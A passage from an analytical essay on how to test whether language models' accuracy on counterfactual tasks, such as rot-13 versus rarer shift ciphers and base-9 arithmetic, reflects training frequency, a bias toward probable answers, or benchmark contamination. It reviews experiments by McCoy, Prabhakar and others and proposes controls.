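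*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compares whole corpora. Models of the same size scored 73.7% on an easy science test after training on FineWeb-Edu, 70.2% after DCLM and 60.8% after C4. The test's vocabulary was also closest to the common words of FineWeb-Edu and furthest from those of C4. But FineWeb-Edu consists of web pages selected for their educational content, so it probably contains more science and more examples of answered questions, as well as more of the test's vocabulary. A comparison of three corpora can't separate the effects of these differences.

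### Practice that web text does not show

Even a perfect count of web text would leave out the data used in later training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on OLMo 2, describes a mid-training stage and a post-training stage after the main pretraining. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* notes that the public index of OLMo 2's pretraining text omits the separate data mix used at the end of pretraining. McCoy and colleagues left later instruction training to future work, arguing that next-word prediction makes up most of training and probably matters more.

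That argument is weaker for a narrow task. A developer can generate a million base-9 sums in minutes and use them in post-training. A tester who searched the web would conclude that base 9 was rare, see high accuracy, and credit the model with a general ability to add. The tester could also make the opposite mistake if the developer added a million base-10 sums, because the gap between base-10 and base-9 accuracy could grow while the web counts stayed the same.

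If a model's training data is open, testers can count how often each task appears in every training stage and test the model before and after each stage. If accuracy on base 9 jumps after a stage that contains base-9 sums, practice is a likely cause. For closed models, testers can only estimate how common a task is. They can strengthen the case for a frequency effect by using several variants that differ widely in frequency, and by checking whether the same pattern appears in an open model.

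## Testing whether the model leans toward probable answers

GPT-4 was much better at rot-13 than at rarer ciphers, but even in rot-13 it decoded unusual sentences far less accurately than ordinary ones. Since the cipher was the same, the difference can't come from how common the task is.

### Why a probable answer has an advantage

Suppose a model is decoding a sentence that ends "a bridge of their owl". It has reached the last word, and the two candidates are "owl", which is correct, and "own". By Bayes' rule,

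P(output | input) = P(input | output) × P(output) / P(input).

P(input) is the same for both candidates, so it cancels when we divide one by the other:

P(owl | input) / P(own | input) = [P(input | owl) / P(input | own)] × [P(owl) / P(own)].

The first ratio on the right, the evidence, measures how much better the encoded letters fit "owl" than "own". The second, the ratio of the priors, compares how probable each word is before the model takes the encoded letters into account.

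In rot-13, "owl" becomes "bjy" and "own" becomes "bja". A model that had learned the cipher perfectly would give "own" no chance of producing "bjy", so the prior wouldn't matter. A model that has learned it imperfectly gives "own" some chance. Suppose the prior favors "own" by 1,000 to 1, because "a bridge of their own" is a much more ordinary phrase than "a bridge of their owl". If the evidence favors "owl" by only 20 to 1, the combined odds favor "own" by 50 to 1. If the evidence favors "owl" by 10,000 to 1, the combined odds favor "owl" by 10 to 1.

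These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the same prior can cause an error when the model knows a task poorly and do no harm when it knows the task well. McCoy and colleagues point out that in the extreme case, every answer fits the input about equally well, so the output is in effect a sample from the prior. That would explain why GPT-4 gave famous quotations for some rare ciphers.

The derivation describes the problem that a next-word predictor has to solve, and McCoy and colleagues explicitly don't claim that a language model computes the two factors and multiplies them. Ku, Campbell and colleagues argue in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) that a Bayesian analysis can be useful even for a system that only roughly approximates it, partly because the cases where the analysis fails show which behavior needs another explanation.

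### How to vary only the answer's probability

1. Keep the task and the wording of the prompt fixed.
2. Choose sets of correct answers that differ widely in log probability.
3. Match the sets on length, in both characters and tokens, and match the inputs on their own probability.
4. Score the probabilities with a separate language model.
5. Compare accuracy across the sets.

A tester scores a sentence by adding up the log probability of each token given the text before it. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) does this with GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B, neither of them fine-tuned. Every extra token lowers the sum, so a long answer looks improbable even if all its words are ordinary. The sets therefore need equal numbers of tokens.

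McCoy and colleagues built three sets of 100 sentences. For the high-probability set, they downloaded 50 news articles published within the previous two weeks, to reduce the chance that the models had trained on them. They used GPT-2 to rank the articles' sentences by their most surprising token and took the least surprising ones, leaving out any with grammatical errors, unusual names, or violent or sexual content.

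The researchers made the medium-probability set by replacing words in these sentences. RoBERTa, a language model that fills in blanks, supplied unlikely words with the same number of letters as the originals. They generated at least 20 versions of each sentence and chose the least probable one that was still grammatical. To make the low-probability set, they shuffled the words of the medium-probability sentences, leaving the first and last words in place.

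The table gives an example from each set and the average log probabilities for the rot-13 task, as scored by GPT-2. The last column converts the output score into a typical probability per token, assuming natural logarithms.

| Set | Example of a correct answer | Input | Output | Per output token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Are they now building a bridge of their own? | −302.6 | −58.4 | 1 in 19 |
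| Medium | Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own? | −304.5 | −86.3 | 1 in 80 |
| Low | Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own? | −306.9 | −144.5 | 1 in 1,500 |

The answers in each set average 98.7 characters and 19.7 tokens. The inputs barely differ in probability, because encoded text looks like gibberish whatever sentence it came from.

### What happened to accuracy

GPT-4 did worse on improbable answers in every task:

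| Task | Probable answers, % | Improbable answers, % |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | 51 | 13 |
| Putting reversed words back in order | 97 | 53 |
| Translating Pig Latin into English | 83 | 28 |
| Moving misplaced articles ("a", "an", "the") back | 83 | 2 |
| Joining the first letters of seven words | 76 | 67 |

The first four tasks had 100 items per condition, so each difference has a standard error of at most 7 points. The letter task had 1,000 items per condition and a standard error of about 2 points.

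The article task has the largest drop but the weakest control. Moving a few articles hardly changes a sentence, so when the output is improbable, the input is too. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran the task in both directions, using only ordinary sentences and their altered versions. GPT-4 scored 83% when it restored "for moment a" to "for a moment", and 57% when it produced the altered version. With articles misplaced the other way, as in "a for moment", it scored 62% when restoring the ordinary sentence and 5% when producing the altered one. Accuracy was higher both times when the output was the ordinary sentence, which suggests that the output's probability matters more than the input's.

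The letter task is the most tightly controlled. All the question and answer words had seven letters and two tokens, and the question words all came from the most probable fifth of the list. Only how common the answer was varied, from words like STOPPED to words like GAMELIN, which GPT-4 wrote as GAMENIL. The effect was smaller here than in the other tasks, at 9 points for GPT-4 and 21 for GPT-3.5.

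McCoy and colleagues extended the tests to five models and found a significant effect of output probability in all but two cases. The exceptions were Gemini 1.0, which scored zero on the cipher whatever the answer, and Claude 3, which showed no significant effect in the letter task.

McCoy and colleagues' counting task is the most relevant to a study of arithmetic because its answers are numbers. They picked out the 12 numbers up to 100 that are at least twice as common in web text as each of their four nearest neighbors, mostly multiples of 10, plus 45, 75 and 95. They then compared accuracy on lists of these lengths with accuracy on lists one or two items longer or shorter. Each number equals the average of its four neighbors, so the two groups of lists have the same average length. Accuracy was much higher for the common numbers. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4 was right 97% of the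 time when there were 30 letters to count and 17% of the time when there were 29.

A base-9 study could use this design to compare sums whose answer is a common number, such as 100, with sums whose answer is 101 or 102, keeping the number of carries the same. If accuracy is about the same for both groups, the probability of the answer is unlikely to explain much of the accuracy gap between base 9 and base 10.

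### Errors in a predicted direction

Lower accuracy on improbable answers could mean that the model leans toward more probable ones, or just that those items are harder. The sentences with one altered word, such as "owl" in place of "own", are a better test because the hypothesis predicts a particular wrong answer, in this case "own".

McCoy and colleagues altered each word by at most two single-character edits and kept the sentence grammatical. GPT-4 turned "chanted" back into "changed", "otters" into "others" and "beige" into "big". Such errors outnumbered correct answers whether the researchers compared whole sentences or only the altered words.

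Some errors don't fit this pattern. When GPT-4 decoded a sentence about a decision in a rarer cipher, it wrote "decryption", which is much less common in ordinary text than the correct word, "decision". The prompt was about ciphers, and several of GPT-4's answers contained related words. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the general probability of the output can't explain these errors. A tester who uses GPT-2 to score answers without the prompt would miss the prompt's influence, so checking whether wrong answers are related to words or numbers in the prompt is also useful.

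GPT-4's accuracy at decoding rot-13 still depended significantly on output probability even when the prompt asked it to work step by step or showed a worked chain of thought.

### Why the question's probability matters less

To study input probability, McCoy and colleagues reversed the cipher task and had GPT-4 encode the English sentences. The three sets now differed in the probability of the input, while the outputs were all gibberish. GPT-4 scored 21% on the high-probability sentences, 10% on the medium ones and 11% on the low ones.

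A 10-point difference has a standard error of about 5 points here, so the evidence is much weaker than for decoding. A finer measure, the number of single-character edits between GPT-4's answer and the correct one, also differed significantly, rising from 7.9 for high-probability sentences to 10.4 for low-probability ones.

Accuracy was lower on the medium set than on the high set, but it did not fall further on the low set, which contains the medium set's words in a different order. Encoding seems to have been harder with rarer words but no harder when those words were shuffled. This fits McCoy and colleagues' suggestion that GPT-4 may have memorized the encoded forms of particular words instead of learning rot-13 as a general rule.

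Input probability did not significantly affect GPT-4's performance when it reversed sentences, translated them into Pig Latin or joined first letters. In counting, the effects were mostly small and went in both directions. GPT-4 was slightly better at counting emojis than letters, although letters are far more common.

McCoy and colleagues explain the asymmetry by arguing that a rare input lowers accuracy only if the task requires knowledge that the model gains mainly by seeing that input. An improbable output, they say, lowers accuracy in those cases too, but also whenever the model is unsure of the answer, which is most of the time.

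In one test, GPT-4 had to give the birthdays of public figures, which requires knowledge of each person because a birthday can't be worked out from a name. It was right for 99% of the people whose names are most common on the web and 23% of those with the least common names. The groups had the same birthdays, so the correct answers were equally probable as text.

Their other argument for the asymmetry is less convincing. Encoding and decoding are the same operation in rot-13, but GPT-4 scored 51% when decoding ordinary sentences and 21% when encoding them. McCoy and colleagues infer that the probability of the output matters more than that of the input. But the encoded sentences are also longer, at about 46 tokens compared with 20 for plain English. If GPT-4 made errors at the same rate per token in both directions, 51% accuracy over 20 tokens would become about 20% over 46, close to the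 21% it scored.

Reversing word order gives a fairer comparison, because both versions of the sentence have about 20 tokens. GPT-4 scored 97% when the output was ordinary English and 86% when it was backward. GPT-3.5 scored 74% and 46%, respectively. These results support the asymmetry, though GPT-4's difference is much smaller than in the cipher task.

### Practiced words and jumbled sentences

The model may also have had more practice with probable answers. In rot-13, "the" becomes "gur", which anyone who reads much rot-13 will learn to recognize. McCoy and colleagues make a similar point about "time" and the rarer word "emit". Some of the drop from 51% to 13% may therefore occur because the model has seen the encoded forms of rare words less often, which is closer to a training-frequency effect.

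The three sets help separate these explanations. Practice with individual words could explain a drop in accuracy from the high set to the medium set, but not from the medium set to the low set, because those two sets share the same words. Studies should therefore report all three scores, not just the high and low ones.

GPT-4's errors on the "owl" sentences could still come from practice, since it has probably seen "bja" ("own") more often than "bjy" ("owl"). A tester could check this by putting both words in both kinds of context. If GPT-4 decodes "bjy" correctly in a sentence about a bird hooting at night but writes "own" after "a bridge of their", it can decode the word, and the context must have caused the error.

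Restoring reversed word order requires no knowledge of encoded words, so practice with them can't explain the drop from 97% to 53%. But a jumbled sentence may be harder to copy, just as people lose their place more easily in a random list of words than in a sentence. In one case, the correct answer began "True, not was totally he pleased", and GPT-4 swapped "totally" and "he".

One control is to ask the model to repeat the jumbled sentences unchanged. If it makes no mistakes, copying is not the problem. If it does make mistakes, the result is ambiguous, because a bias toward probable text would also cause copying errors. Earlier research found that models asked to repeat a sentence containing a typo often corrected it.

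Some indirect evidence goes against the copying explanation. GPT-4 reversed the word order of ordinary and jumbled sentences about equally well, so it could evidently find and move the words of a jumbled sentence. However, all the outputs in that version of the task were improbable.

The letter task avoids most of these problems because its answers are single words and the model doesn't have to decode anything. Its results, together with the errors in a predicted direction, make a good case that the output-probability effect is real in these models. But the 38-point drop in rot-13 can't be used to estimate how much improbable answers lower accuracy in base 9, because a news sentence and a jumble of words differ far more in probability than two numbers such as 89 and 100.

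### Subtracting the prior

If testers can see the probabilities that a model gives to possible answers, they can try to remove the influence of the prior. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, do this for multiple-choice questions. They score each option as

log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | neutral prompt),

where the neutral prompt is a short phrase such as "the answer is:", without the question. Subtracting logarithms is the same as dividing probabilities. In the invented example, the model favors "own" by 50 to 1 and the prior favors it by 1,000 to 1. Dividing the first ratio by the second leaves 20 to 1 in favor of "owl", which is the evidence alone.

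Holtzman and colleagues intended the correction for a slightly different problem. A model asked what a man should use to submerge himself in water may give most of its probability to "bathtub", leaving little for the correct option, "whirlpool bath". The correction compensates for the rarer wording.

The table shows its effect on four tests for the largest GPT-3 model. The second column gives the model's accuracy when it picks the most probable option after the neutral prompt, without seeing the question.

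| Test | Without the question, % | Most probable answer, % | After the correction, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 10.6 | 33.2 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 16.3 | 61.0 | 66.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 36.2 | 73.5 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag | 43.5 | 57.6 | 53.5 |

Random guessing would score about 20% on CommonsenseQA and 25% on the others. On OpenBookQA, the prior alone did much worse than guessing, so it was pulling the model toward wrong answers, and removing it raised accuracy a great deal. On ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, the correct answers tended to be the more probable ones, so removing the prior took away useful information. Higher accuracy after the correction is therefore a sign that the prior was misleading the model on that test, but lower accuracy doesn't mean the prior had no influence.

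The result also depends on the neutral prompt. Holtzman and colleagues found that estimates of an answer's probability without any context "vary wildly", so they wrote a prompt for each kind of task. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) cites an earlier finding that a version with a generic prompt, such as "A:", improved accuracy on only 5 of 17 datasets. It also suggests that the benefit may depend on the model's overall capability.

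Counterfactual tasks are usually free-response rather than multiple-choice. *Diverse Retrieval-Augmented In-Context Learning for Dialogue State Tracking* (2023) adapts the correction to generated answers that must follow a fixed format. For arithmetic, it may be enough to compare a few candidates. If a model answers 89 to 27 + 62 in base 9, a tester can score "89" and the correct answer, "100", after the question and again after several neutral prompts. If "100" scores higher after the neutral prompts, subtracting the prior increases the margin by which "89" outscores "100", so output probability is not a plausible cause of the error.

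The correction can't separate contamination from a training-frequency effect, because either can make 89 look like the better fit to the question. It also helps little when the model writes a chain of thought, since the probability of the final answer then depends mostly on the earlier steps. When a model writes a chain of thought or its probabilities aren't available, testers have to vary the correct answers instead.

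## Varying the factors together: the shift-cipher experiments

Prabhakar and colleagues used shift ciphers to cross task frequency with answer probability in a single experiment. They also varied how much counting each cipher needs, to check whether the common ciphers were just easier.

### Why a cipher suits the purpose

Decoding a shift of *k* takes min(*k*, 26 − *k*) steps per letter, because a solver can count in either direction. A shift of 25, for example, can be undone by moving each letter one place forward instead of 25 places back, so it takes one step, as does a shift of 1. A shift of 4 takes four steps, and the most common shift, 13, takes 13, which is the maximum. If a model does better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 4, easier counting can't be the reason.

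In a shift-cipher task, any string of letters can be the correct answer, so researchers can choose how probable the answer is. They have less freedom with arithmetic, since 27 + 62 in base 9 can only be 100. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) covers tasks that are more ordinary, including school math and counting, and replaces either the things mentioned in the question or the task format with less common ones. But in many such tasks, changing the question also changes the answer.

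### The words, shifts and prompts

Prabhakar and colleagues made words by joining a three-letter token that can start a word to a four-letter token that can continue one, so every correct answer had seven letters and two tokens. To score a word such as "mariner", they took the log probability that GPT-2 assigns to the sentence *The word is "mariner"* and subtracted the log probability of the part before the word. They included the closing quotation mark because it shows that the word has ended.

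They sorted the words into five groups, evenly spaced by log probability. The most probable group contained ordinary words such as "mariner", "shrines" and "paywall", and the least probable contained nonsense such as "xcbrouw" and "jsxrouw". Each group had 150 words, 100 for testing the model and 50 for checking the statistical analysis. With 25 shifts, the 500 test words gave 12,500 items for each prompt.

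The models were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B. Each of the four prompts included one worked example:

| Prompt | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Standard | Decode the word directly |
| Letter by letter | Write down each decoded letter, then the word |
| Letters as numbers | Convert each letter to a number using a table in the prompt, subtract the shift and convert back |
| Numbers only | Apply the same shift to a sequence of numbers |

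With the standard prompt, GPT-4 scored zero on most shifts. Decoding letter by letter raised its average to 32%. With numbers only, it was nearly perfect, and most of its few failures were answers cut off by the length limit.

The number task checks whether difficulty explains GPT-4's low accuracy on words. GPT-4 could evidently subtract a shift, wrap around at 26 and keep its place in a sequence, so none of these steps explains it. Unlike the number task, the third prompt requires converting letters, but it supplies the conversion table. GPT-4 did better with that prompt than when decoding letter by letter, but it was still most accurate on the common shifts.

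### A predicted curve for each process

Before analyzing the results, Prabhakar and colleagues worked out how accuracy should change with the shift under four ways of solving the task:

| Process | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| Exact rule-following | 100% at every shift |
| Rule-following with occasional slips | Falls as the number of steps grows |
| Memorization, meaning practice with particular shifts | Follows how common each shift is, with a spike at 13 |
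| Favoring probable answers | Much higher for probable words than for improbable ones |

The second process has two versions. If the model only moves letters backward, it should get steadily worse as the shift grows from 1 to 25. If it moves them in whichever direction is shorter, it should get worse up to a shift of 13 and then improve.

Suppose, for illustration, that each step succeeds 99% of the time. If the model moves in the shorter direction, it gets a seven-letter word right with probability 0.99 raised to the power 7 × min(*k*, 26 − *k*), which is 93% for a shift of 1, 75% for 4 and 40% for 13. For a shift of 25, the probability is also 93%, but it drops to 17% if the model always moves backward.

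GPT-4's results combined three of the four patterns. Accuracy fell as the shift increased from 1 to 12 and recovered as it approached 25, except for a jump at 13, where slips alone would make accuracy lowest. Accuracy was also much higher for probable words. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar trends.

The spike at 13 may also come partly from the symmetry of the cipher. GPT-4 sometimes moved letters in the wrong direction. When the correct shift *k* was between 20 and 23, for example, many of its letters matched a shift of 26 − *k* instead. At a shift of 13, this mistake does not change the answer, because 13 places forward and 13 places back lead to the same letter. To measure this effect, a tester could count wrong-direction letters as correct at every shift and see how much of the spike remains.

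These scores also depend on the models and prompts. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025), Claude 3.5 decoded 98% of Caesar-cipher texts exactly and GPT-4o decoded 66%. The method for generating instructions in *Strategy-Induct* (2026) improved accuracy more on less common shifts than on more common ones, possibly because the instructions explained how to wrap around at the end of the alphabet.

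### The regression

To test the factors together, Prabhakar and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to GPT-4's answers. If *p* is the probability of a correct answer, the model is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁*I* + β₂*A* + β₃*F* + β₄*k* + β₅ min(*k*, 26 − *k*).

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer. Each β is the change in the log-odds when its predictor rises by one unit and the others stay the same. The predictors are:

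- *I*, the log probability of the encoded word, which tests for an effect of input probability.
- *A*, the log probability of the correct answer. A positive β₂ means that the model does better on probable answers.
- *F*, how often the shift appears in C4. A positive β₃ is the sign of a training-frequency effect.
- *k*, the shift itself, which counts the steps if the model only moves letters backward.
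- min(*k*, 26 − *k*), which counts the steps if the model takes the shorter direction.

Answer probability, shift frequency and the number of steps all had statistically significant effects, but the probability of the encoded word did not.

The paper gives p-values but no coefficients, so we can't tell how much each factor mattered. The p-value for frequency probably also overstates the certainty, because the 12,500 items cover only 25 shifts and every item with the same shift has the same value of *F*. Since 13 is by far the most common shift, *F* mostly separates rot-13 from the rest, so β₃ would also reflect anything else special about rot-13, including its symmetry.

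C4 is also only a stand-in for GPT-4's training data. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate a model's bias toward particular shifts. The researchers show the model random strings and ask which shift produced them. No shift fits a random string better than any other, so a consistent bias in the answers must come from the model. A tester could use these estimates alongside the corpus counts, though a model may be biased toward naming a shift that it is bad at decoding.

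### Two shifts and two kinds of word

Prabhakar and colleagues give detailed results for two shifts, each with 100 probable and 100 improbable words. GPT-4's final answers were correct this often:

| | Probable words | Improbable words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rot-13 | 70% | 26% | 44 points |
| Rot-4 | 53% | 8% | 45 points |
| Difference | 17 points | 18 points | |

In percentage points, the effects of the two factors add up, with almost no interaction. Improbable answers reduce accuracy by about the same amount in both ciphers, and rot-4 reduces it by about the same amount with both kinds of word. The order in which a tester changes the factors therefore makes hardly any difference to how much of the total 62-point drop is attributed to each.

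The pattern is different when measured in odds, with each factor mattering more when the other was unfavorable. Going from probable to improbable words reduced the odds of a correct answer by a factor of 6.6 with rot-13, from 70 right for every 30 wrong to 26 for every 74, and by a factor of 13 with rot-4. These reductions are about 1.9 and 2.6 in log-odds. On the same log-odds scale, the difference between the two ciphers was 0.7 with probable words and 1.4 with improbable ones.

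Neither scale is the true one. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, a psychology paper, notes that a change of scale can remove some interactions entirely. It can also create them. *Non-significant p-values?* explains that a logistic regression with no interaction terms still implies interactions in the probabilities. If improbable answers had lowered the log-odds of a correct response by 1.9 in both ciphers, GPT-4 would have scored about 15% on improbable words in rot-4. Its accuracy there would have dropped by 38 points, compared with 44 points in rot-13.

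The experiment is also too small to show, on either scale, whether the factors interact. The estimated interaction is 1 point with a standard error of about 9 points, or 0.7 in log-odds with a standard error of about 0.5. A study that reports an interaction, or the lack of one, should give the scale and the margin of error.

High scores can also hide an interaction. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that OpenAI's o1-preview did about equally well on rot-13 and rot-12 when the answers were probable, but better on rot-13 than on rot-12 when the answers were improbable.

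Rot-13's 17- and 18-point advantages over rot-4 probably understate the effect of practice. Rot-13 takes 13 steps per letter and rot-4 takes four, so without any difference in practice rot-13 should have scored lower. Rot-12 and rot-14 would be fairer comparisons, since each takes 12 steps in the shorter direction around the alphabet.

### When the written steps and the answer disagree

GPT-4 wrote out each decoded letter before giving the word, so Prabhakar and colleagues could check whether the letters matched the final answer. The table rearranges their counts, each out of 100 words. A chain of decoded letters counts as correct only if all seven letters are correct.

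| Cipher and words | Chain right | Final answer right | Chain right, answer wrong | Chain wrong, answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rot-4, probable | 26 | 53 | 7 | 34 |
| Rot-4, improbable | 21 | 8 | 14 | 1 |
| Rot-13, probable | 16 | 70 | 1 | 55 |
| Rot-13, improbable | 16 | 26 | 9 | 19 |

Answer probability hardly affected the chains. With rot-13, GPT-4 wrote 16 correct chains for high-probability words and 16 for low-probability words, and with rot-4 the two counts differed by only five. Nearly all of the output-probability effect arose when GPT-4 turned the letters into a word.

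At that point, GPT-4 often repaired a faulty chain if the answer was a common word. For example, it could correct "mariger" to "mariner". With rot-4, repairs outnumbered new errors for probable words, raising the score from 26 to 53. For improbable words, GPT-4 answered wrongly after 14 of its 21 correct chains and repaired only one faulty chain. Favoring probable text therefore helped with probable words and hurt with improbable ones, as the Bayesian argument predicts when the decoded letters are uncertain.

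Prabhakar and colleagues write on their poster that individual steps are usually correct but final answers often are not. This is compatible with the low chain scores, because if errors were independent, 16 correct chains in 100 would mean that GPT-4 got each letter right about 77% of the time. But the final answers were less accurate than the complete chains in only one of the four conditions, rot-4 with improbable words. They were more accurate in the other three.

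The clearest evidence for a training-frequency effect is in the last column. With improbable words, GPT-4 reached the right answer after 19 of 84 wrong chains in rot-13, but after only 1 of 79 in rot-4. A preference for common words can't explain how GPT-4 recovered a string such as "xcbrouw", and it is unlikely to have seen such strings in encoded form. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had two routes to the answer in rot-13, one through the letters written in the chain and another, learned in training, directly from the encoded word. With rot-4, it may have had only the first route.

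The direct route alone was not enough. When the researchers had GPT-4 write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter, its accuracy dropped to about the level of the standard prompt, even when they told it to think of the letter without writing it. Writing the letters therefore helped GPT-4, even though it did not always follow them.

The worked example in the prompt mattered much less. GPT-4 did about as well when the example contained random letters, or when the prompt described rot-13 but the example used a shift of 14. It was apparently relying on what it already knew about rot-13, so a counterfactual study can't assume that a model learns a changed rule from the example in its prompt. The same test with a rare shift would show whether the example matters more when the model knows less about the shift.

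Mismatches also occur in other tasks. In *GRACE* (2026), which tests whether each reasoning step is faithful to a given text, 49.5% of the chains with at least one unfaithful step still ended in the correct answer. In some cases, the model had replaced information in the text with remembered facts that happened to lead to the same answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) uses the term "restoration error" for a mistake that a model silently corrects later. It counts these errors only when the final answer is correct, so its method would detect GPT-4's 34 repaired chains for probable words in rot-4 but not the 14 spoiled chains for improbable words.

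In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) had GPT-4o write out a complete table of letter substitutions before encoding or decoding a text. The tables were correct, but with real words GPT-4o got only 80% of the texts right at a shift of 3, 10% at a shift of 6 and 2% at a shift of 9. Its errors therefore came from applying the rule, not from working it out, and they were far more common with the rarer shifts.

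Counterfactual studies that use a chain of thought should therefore score the steps and the final answer separately. If a model works out both columns of 27 + 62 correctly in base 9 and then answers 89, it can carry at nine and made its error in the final answer.

### What the experiment leaves mixed together

Prabhakar and colleagues tested for practice with particular shifts but not for contamination. Each question in their experiment is a single encoded word, so a web page that gives "znevare" and its solution, "mariner", contains a test item. Such pages are more likely to exist for common words than for nonsense, and for rot-13 than for rot-4. Contamination could therefore have raised the score in only one of the four conditions, rot-13 with probable words.

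If contamination had raised that score a lot, answer probability should have appeared to matter more in rot-13 than in rot-4. Its effect was almost identical in the two ciphers when measured in percentage points, and smaller in rot-13 when measured in log-odds. This is some evidence against a large contribution from contamination, but only if the effects of the other factors would have been additive on the chosen scale without it. The standard error is also about 9 points, so a contribution of 10 or 15 points could easily go undetected.

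Musawi and Lu found a different pattern with GPT-4o. They used 25 texts made of real words and 25 made of nonsense words, and a prompt that left the model free to write out its reasoning:

| Task and text | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding, real words | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Decoding, nonsense | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| Encoding, real words | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| Encoding, nonsense | 4% | 0% | 4% |

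They attribute the lower scores on both rarer shifts and nonsense to contamination. The lower scores on rarer shifts are better described as a training-frequency effect, since they explain them by saying that a shift of 3 is more common on the web. The lower scores on nonsense could be due to contamination, because GPT-4o may have memorized the encoded forms of real words, but it could also be favoring probable answers when it decodes a text.

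The encoding results help separate these two explanations. At a shift of 3, GPT-4o encoded 16 of the 25 real texts correctly but only one of the nonsense texts. Memory for particular encoded words can explain this difference, but the probability of the answer can't, because an encoded text is gibberish whether or not the original words were real. The advantage of a shift of 3 also disappeared when the model decoded nonsense, as expected if GPT-4o had learned words in that cipher rather than a general rule for shifting letters. With 25 texts per condition, though, the decoding scores on nonsense are too imprecise to rule out a modest advantage. Nonsense may also split into more tokens than real words, which would make it harder to encode.

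### A condition that would test for contamination

The missing condition needs words that are equally probable as answers but differ in whether their encoded forms are likely to be in the training data. A tester could build it in four steps:

1. Take a large set of common seven-letter words, encode them in rot-13 and search a public corpus for the results.
2. Divide the words into those whose encoded forms appear and those whose encoded forms do not.
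3. Match the two groups on log probability and on the number of tokens, both for the words and for their encoded forms.
4. Test both groups in rot-13 and in rot-4.

If the model recalls encoded words, it should do better on the first group in rot-13 but not in rot-4, where neither group is likely to have appeared in encoded form. If it has only practiced the cipher, it should do about equally well on both groups in rot-13. If it does better on the first group in both ciphers, those words are probably easier for some other reason, which testing in rot-13 alone could not distinguish from recall.

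The groups would have to be large. With accuracy near 60%, the difference between the two comparisons has a standard error of about 10 points with 100 words in each group and about 4 points with 600. Words in the second group may have appeared in GPT-4's training data without appearing in the public corpus, which would make contamination look smaller than it was.

A rougher version requires no new model runs. Prabhakar and colleagues published the word lists, the models' outputs and the regression in their code repository, *deciphering cot* (2024). Anyone could count how often each encoded word appears in a public corpus and add that count to the regression as a sixth predictor. If a higher count went with higher accuracy even among words of similar probability and within a single shift, that would suggest recall of particular words, since cipher frequency and answer probability would differ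 little between the items.

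## Controlling the training data to settle the cause

About 24% of the questions in MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, appear word for word in the training data of OLMo 2. *Gaperon* (2025) compares models' accuracy on these questions with their accuracy on the rest. On humanities questions, OLMo 2 7B did 11.0 points better on those in its training data. This may not be the effect of a leak, because Llama 3.1 8B, which another company trained on its own data, did 14.2 points better on the same questions.

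Llama may do better on leaked questions because it trained on the web pages that contain them, or because the questions people copy onto web pages are easier. We can't tell which from the scores, because nobody chose at random which questions leaked. Every test on a finished model has this weakness, including the comparisons of common and rare tasks. Researchers can avoid it by controlling the training data. If they decide by coin toss which items to include, the included items differ from the others only by chance, so a large difference in accuracy must come from including them.

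### Adding test items

In *Train Once, Answer All*, researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on 210 billion tokens, after mixing in benchmark questions with their correct answers. Four copies of a question raised accuracy by about 1 point, and 144 copies raised it by 19 points. The effect was larger in larger models. The researchers ran nine other experiments in the same training run, but they tested for interference with this one and found none.

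A few copies of a test item have little effect partly because models forget them as training continues. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) inserted whole benchmarks partway through the training of OLMo 7B. After 13% of the remaining training, the model's accuracy on two of the benchmarks no longer differed significantly from that of an uncontaminated model. Finding a test item in a corpus is therefore weak evidence that it raised the score, especially if the model saw it early in training.

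However, the effect of a leak can come back. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, trained each of four small Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models on another 25 billion tokens. In one version, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of the test items from GSM8K and MBPP, a set of short Python problems. The contaminated models' scores jumped, then fell back to about the level of the clean models. After both versions had the same post-training, which contained no test items, the contaminated models scored higher again, by more than 2 points in nearly every case.

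Each of these gaps is small. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so a difference between two models has a standard error of up to about 2 points, and the study's error bars leave out variation between training runs. The evidence is that the gap reappeared in almost every model. That pattern is still a good reason to test for contamination after post-training, even if a test on the base model found none.

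Kocyigit and Yildirim also measured whether the contaminated models had gained anything beyond the leaked items. They used GSMPlus, which consists of edited GSM8K questions, and calculated

*d* = (contaminated − clean, on GSM8K) − (contaminated − clean, on GSMPlus).

If the model only recalls items, the first difference is positive and the second is about zero. If the leaked items served as practice, both are positive and *d* is small. After supervised fine-tuning (further training on worked examples), the contaminated models had an advantage only on the leaked benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, they also did somewhat better on GSMPlus and on HumanEval, the programming benchmark. The gain on GSMPlus is weak evidence of practice on its own, because remembering a question may help with an edited version of it. The gain on HumanEval is better evidence, because its problems are not edited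 versions of MBPP's.

*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) provides the clearest case of pure recall. Researchers trained separate models on corpora with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems. They then changed either the wording of the problems or the numbers in them. Either change reduced accuracy to that of an uncontaminated model, regardless of model size or the number of copies, so the models had memorized the test problems without learning anything more general from them.

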